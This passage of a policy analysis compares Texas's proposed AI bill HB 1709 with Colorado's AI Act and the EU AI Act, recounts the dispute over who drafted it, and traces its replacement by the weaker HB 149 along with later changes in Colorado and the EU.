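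Texas administrative law also weakens his reading. The Texas Supreme Court (2001) held that a state agency has only the powers the Legislature expressly gives it. The Texas Attorney General has also written in an opinion that an agency's rules may not impose burdens beyond those in the statute. The Council would have struggled to justify new duties for private companies as necessary for advising state agencies.

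Ball's best argument is that the bill expressly mentioned standards for development and deployment, and private companies do much of that work. In *GA-0845*, an opinion issued as attorney general, Abbott said the decisive test was whether a rule was in harmony with the general objectives of the act. A court applying that test might have allowed broad standards. Even if the standards were not binding, the attorney general could have cited them as evidence of what reasonable care required, which would have given companies a reason to follow them.

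The October draft supported Ball's reading better, since the Council's purposes there included ensuring that AI development in Texas was "safe, ethical, and in the public interest". In the filed bill, the Council was to pursue a similar aim by finding gaps in existing law and making recommendations to the Legislature. The bill left unclear whether the Council's standards could bind companies, but the Council had no power to punish violations, which made it a much weaker regulator than Ball described. HB 149 avoided this uncertainty by forbidding the new Council to adopt binding rules or guidance (Texas Legislature, 2025).

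### The testing sandbox and other provisions

HB 1709 also included a "sandbox", a programme for testing AI systems under lighter regulation for up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause. According to Pluribus News, Capriglione told stakeholders in October that exempting such tests and low-risk systems would help keep Texas "a friendly environment for innovation". Applicants had to assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. Participants were still subject to the six bans and had to report every quarter to the state's Department of Information Resources.

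Roberts objected in Bloomberg Government that the sandbox offered only temporary relief. Even during the 36 months, it may not have offered much. Chapter 552 provided for participants to deploy systems as well as test them, but the exemption from the duties in chapter 551 covered only research, testing and other "pre-deployment activities". The attorney general could not seek civil penalties over systems that companies kept away from customers before deployment, even if the companies had not joined the sandbox.

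The bill would have amended Texas privacy law to let consumers find out whether companies used their personal data in AI systems and opt out of its sale for that purpose. It would also have exempted most training of AI systems from the state's biometric privacy rules and created grants to train people in AI at Texas companies, schools and community colleges.

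## The charge of copying Colorado and Europe, and the bill's replacement in 2025

HB 1709's critics said that Capriglione had copied it from Colorado and Europe. Judging by the official texts, they were largely right about the wording. The case that Texas would have had European-style regulation is weaker, because Capriglione left out most of the EU AI Act and raised Colorado's threshold for coverage.

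### Clauses from Colorado

The Colorado AI Act (*Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024) was the model for most of the bill's duties on companies. Both texts used almost identical sentences to require developers to use reasonable care against discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses". Seven of the eight items in the Texas impact assessment repeat Colorado's list nearly word for word, and the other, on cybersecurity, is new. Capriglione also kept Colorado's assessment deadlines and record-keeping rule.

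HB 1709 copied Colorado's risk policy requirement more loosely. Both texts took account of the company's size, the system's use and the sensitivity of the data. Colorado also required companies to review the policy regularly and let them choose among several recognised risk frameworks, while HB 1709 referred most companies to a single federal one.

Some of HB 1709's oddities arose when Capriglione copied provisions from Colorado's law. Colorado excused a company that built a system for its own use from writing the documents that developers give to deployers, because the company was both. It still had to complete an impact assessment. Capriglione moved this exemption into the section on impact assessments, where it excused the company from the assessment instead. The circular presumption of reasonable care also came from Colorado, where it covered only developers and deployers. Capriglione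 extended it to distributors.

Colorado's law required two separate notices. Deployers had to tell people before a high-risk system helped make a decision about them, and companies had to tell people when they were interacting with AI, unless it was obvious. HB 1709 combined these into one notice and required it only for high-risk systems that interact with consumers. A retailer that used a program to rank job applicants would therefore have had to tell them so in Colorado, but arguably not in Texas. Colorado also defined a consumer as any resident, which included applicants. HB 1709 excluded people acting in an employment context from its definition, as Texas's privacy law does.

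The most important deliberate change was to the threshold for treating an AI system's output as a substantial factor in a decision. In Colorado, the output had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. HB 1709 required the output to weigh more than any other factor. A recruiter who used an AI ranking only to choose between similar candidates would have been using a high-risk system in Colorado but not in Texas.

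Colorado's law also gave more rights to people harmed by a system. They could learn the main reasons for the decision, correct wrong data and appeal to a human where technically feasible. Colorado also required companies to publish summaries of their high-risk systems, which HB 1709 did not. However, HB 1709 covered 13 fields, compared with Colorado's eight, and lacked Colorado's exemptions for banks and insurers already under comparable rules.

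### Clauses from the European Union

Colorado's act contained no bans. Five of HB 1709's six bans follow Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Ban | How HB 1709 differed from the EU text |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Hardly at all |
| Exploiting personal traits | Added race, colour, religion, sex and national origin; required only "harm", not "significant harm" |
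| Social scoring | Left out the condition that the score must lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Images gathered from the internet | Banned using the resulting systems to identify people; the EU bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping |
| Inferring sensitive attributes | Added sex, mental health diagnoses and "ethnic orientation"; left out trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation |

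The change to social scoring mattered most. The EU bans a score only if it leads to treatment that is disproportionate, or that harms people in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A landlord who rejects a tenant over political posts might violate that rule, but one who considers unpaid rent would not. The Texas bill omitted these conditions, which made its ban vaguer and wider than the EU's.

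HB 1709's rule on when a buyer becomes a developer comes from *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online through its AI Act Service Desk. The three triggers (rebranding a system, substantially modifying it and giving it a new high-risk purpose) are almost the same in both. The EU law releases the original provider from its duties for that system and generally requires it to help the new provider. HB 1709 did not release the original developer, so a software firm could still have owed a developer's duties for a program that its customer had rebuilt.

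HB 1709's right to an explanation repeats much of *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, including the phrase "clear and meaningful explanations". In the EU, people have this right if they believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, whereas HB 1709 required actual harm. The bill also applied this condition to the right of appeal, which it took from Colorado's law, where people could appeal any adverse decision. A rejected job applicant would therefore have had a weaker right of appeal under HB 1709 than under Colorado's law.

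Another puzzling clause, which required developers to write to the attorney general about a system that "presents risks", follows Article 20 of the EU act. The EU act defines that phrase narrowly, but Capriglione adopted the sentence without the definition, so the clause seemed to cover nearly every developer.

### What Texas left out and what it added

HB 1709 lacked most of the EU's requirements for high-risk systems. Companies would not have needed a conformity assessment, which checks before sale that a system complies with the law. They also would not have needed a CE mark (the EU's label for compliant products), an entry in a public database or a quality management system. The bill had no equivalent of the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

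Capriglione also left out the EU's bans on predicting crime from a person's profile alone, recognising emotions at work or school, and most police use of live facial recognition in public places.

Scherer considered the bill far lighter than the EU's law. He was right about high-risk systems, but some of the bill's bans were broader than the EU's.

Several provisions came from neither law, including the proposed Council's investigations of censorship, the training grants and the ban on systems capable of producing unlawful sexual images. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* would also have required websites and social media platforms to make advertisers agree not to deploy high-risk systems on their services that could expose users to discrimination or banned uses. It would also have made a state agency's use of AI a criterion in the periodic reviews that decide whether the agency should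 continue to exist.

### The dispute over who wrote the bill

Ball traced HB 1709 to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a network of more than 200 state lawmakers convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. In an October 2024 announcement, the forum listed Capriglione on the group's steering committee, along with Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who sponsored Colorado's act (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Eleven days before Capriglione filed HB 1709, the group called for state laws in an open letter, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (IAPP, 2024).

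On 24 January 2025 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about the Forum's role, according to the institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. Polonetsky replied on 25 February in a statement that the Future of Privacy Forum added to its announcement. He wrote that the Forum had played no role in the Texas bill and taken no position on it. He said Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group that President Trump's agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, used to lead.

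Polonetsky also said that more than 90% of the Forum's funding came from the private sector and that its government grants did not pay for the working group. He announced that the Forum would withdraw from the group to protect its reputation for neutrality.

Polonetsky had an obvious interest in denying involvement, but the similar wording is consistent with his denial, because anyone drafting a bill in Texas could have copied Colorado's public act. The bill's European-style bans cannot have come from that act.

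There is some evidence that the group discussed Capriglione's work. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* describes feedback to the lawmakers on a Texas bill, a Connecticut bill and a framework for other states. The group probably made Capriglione more familiar with Colorado's approach, but this evidence doesn't show that the Forum shaped his bill.

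### Other objections and Capriglione's defence

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, objected that HB 1709 would add a third layer of discrimination law to the existing federal and state layers. The bill's definition of discrimination covered only what was already unlawful, which partly answers the objection. But companies that had not discriminated against anyone would still have had to complete paperwork or face fines. The objection is therefore sound as a complaint about compliance costs, but it doesn't show that the new duties were redundant, since the older laws mostly apply after someone has suffered discrimination.

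Omaar also warned of a patchwork of state laws. That warning partly conflicts with the charge of copying, because a company can comply more easily with two similar laws than with two different ones. Colorado's law and HB 1709 both accepted an impact assessment prepared for another law if it was reasonably similar, so one document might have served in both states. HB 1709 would also have overridden Texas cities' rules on high-risk systems. But a company would still have had to decide separately in each state whether its system was high-risk, and Capriglione's changes to the threshold made that harder.

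Roberts, in the Bloomberg commentary, and the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation warned that Texas would lose innovation and investment. But leaving Texas would not have helped a company much, because HB 1709 covered businesses that sold products or services to Texans, wherever they were based, and would have placed few duties on a company that only trained models or ran a data centre in the state. The more plausible risks were that companies would keep some products away from Texan customers, or that smaller suppliers would lose business to firms that could afford the compliance work. The small-business exemption would have limited the second effect.

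The most politically important objection was that a Republican was proposing the bill while his party was turning against AI regulation. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, later attacked HB 1709 directly. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* said the original bill would impose "broad liability on AI developers" and raise costs for businesses and consumers. In the accompanying letter to Polonetsky, the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) asked how the Forum had used federal grants.

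Capriglione defended the bill as a "red state model" for AI regulation. The sandbox, the small-business exemption and the concern with censorship partly support that description. But the bill's main duties came from a law that Democrats had sponsored, so conservative critics had good reason to doubt that label.

### How HB 149 replaced it

According to BillTrack50, the House referred HB 1709 to the Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency on 14 March 2025, almost three months after it was filed. Capriglione filed HB 149 on the same day, and HB 1709 went no further. Cruz's letter is dated 7 April, so it cannot have caused the replacement, but the dispute with Thierer and the Forum's withdrawal both came before HB 149 was filed.

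HB 1709 had only one sponsor, while the House's version of HB 149 listed four representatives besides Capriglione. The House passed HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 on 23 April. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act including design requirements* dates the bill's final adoption to 1 June, three weeks before Abbott signed it.

The table compares HB 1709 with the enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025).

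| Subject | HB 1709 | HB 149 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care, risk policies and impact assessments | Required for high-risk systems | None | Dropped |
| Appeal and explanation | Rights against deployers | None | Dropped |
| Discrimination | Companies had to guard against it | Ban on systems developed or deployed with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Weakened |
| Notice of AI use | High-risk systems that interact with consumers | Government agencies and health care providers | Weakened for most companies |
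| Manipulation | Deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | Intentionally encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Weakened |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone covered | Banned for government bodies | Weakened |
| Unlawful sexual images | Ban on systems "capable of" producing them | Ban on systems made with that sole intent | Weakened |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days | Weakened |
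| Texas Artificial Intelligence Council | Could adopt rules, with unclear reach | May not issue binding rules or guidance | Weakened |
| Sandbox | Up to 36 months | Up to 36 months | Kept |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered | Widened |

The intent standard changed the law's purpose. HB 1709 would have required a retailer to look for and reduce unintended bias in its hiring program. Under HB 149, the attorney general must prove intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone is not enough. Federal employment law still applies, but HB 149 gives the retailer no new reason to check the program.

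Under HB 149, a company with no discriminatory intent does not need the rubber-stamping that Scherer feared. After the final vote, Capriglione called the bill the nation's "most robust, outcomes-based AI regulatory framework", according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*. The term "outcomes-based" fits the law poorly, because a discriminatory outcome does not prove a violation.

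Abbott signed even this version with reservations. Congress was then considering whether to block state AI laws, and Abbott wrote in his signing statement, printed with the act, that the final form of federal law was unclear. If it prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, he wrote, he would instruct Texas agencies to make sure the state did not lose federal funding.

### The three laws in December 2026

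HB 1709 would have taken effect on 1 September 2025, five months before the original start date of Colorado's 2024 act. Colorado's legislators postponed that act to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Rodriguez sponsored both laws, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

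The new Colorado law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It requires documentation and transparency and gives consumers certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and no impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Colorado dropped the main duties that Capriglione had copied about 14 months after he dropped them himself. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

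The EU has kept its rules for high-risk systems but postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The bans that Capriglione adapted have applied since 2 February 2025.

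On 2 December 2026 a further EU ban took effect, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider violates the ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if that result is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A developer of a general image generator can therefore comply by installing good safeguards. HB 1709 had included a similar ban two years earlier, but it did not assure developers that safeguards would be enough.

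The Texas Legislature's next regular session, the first since HB 149 took effect, begins in January 2027.
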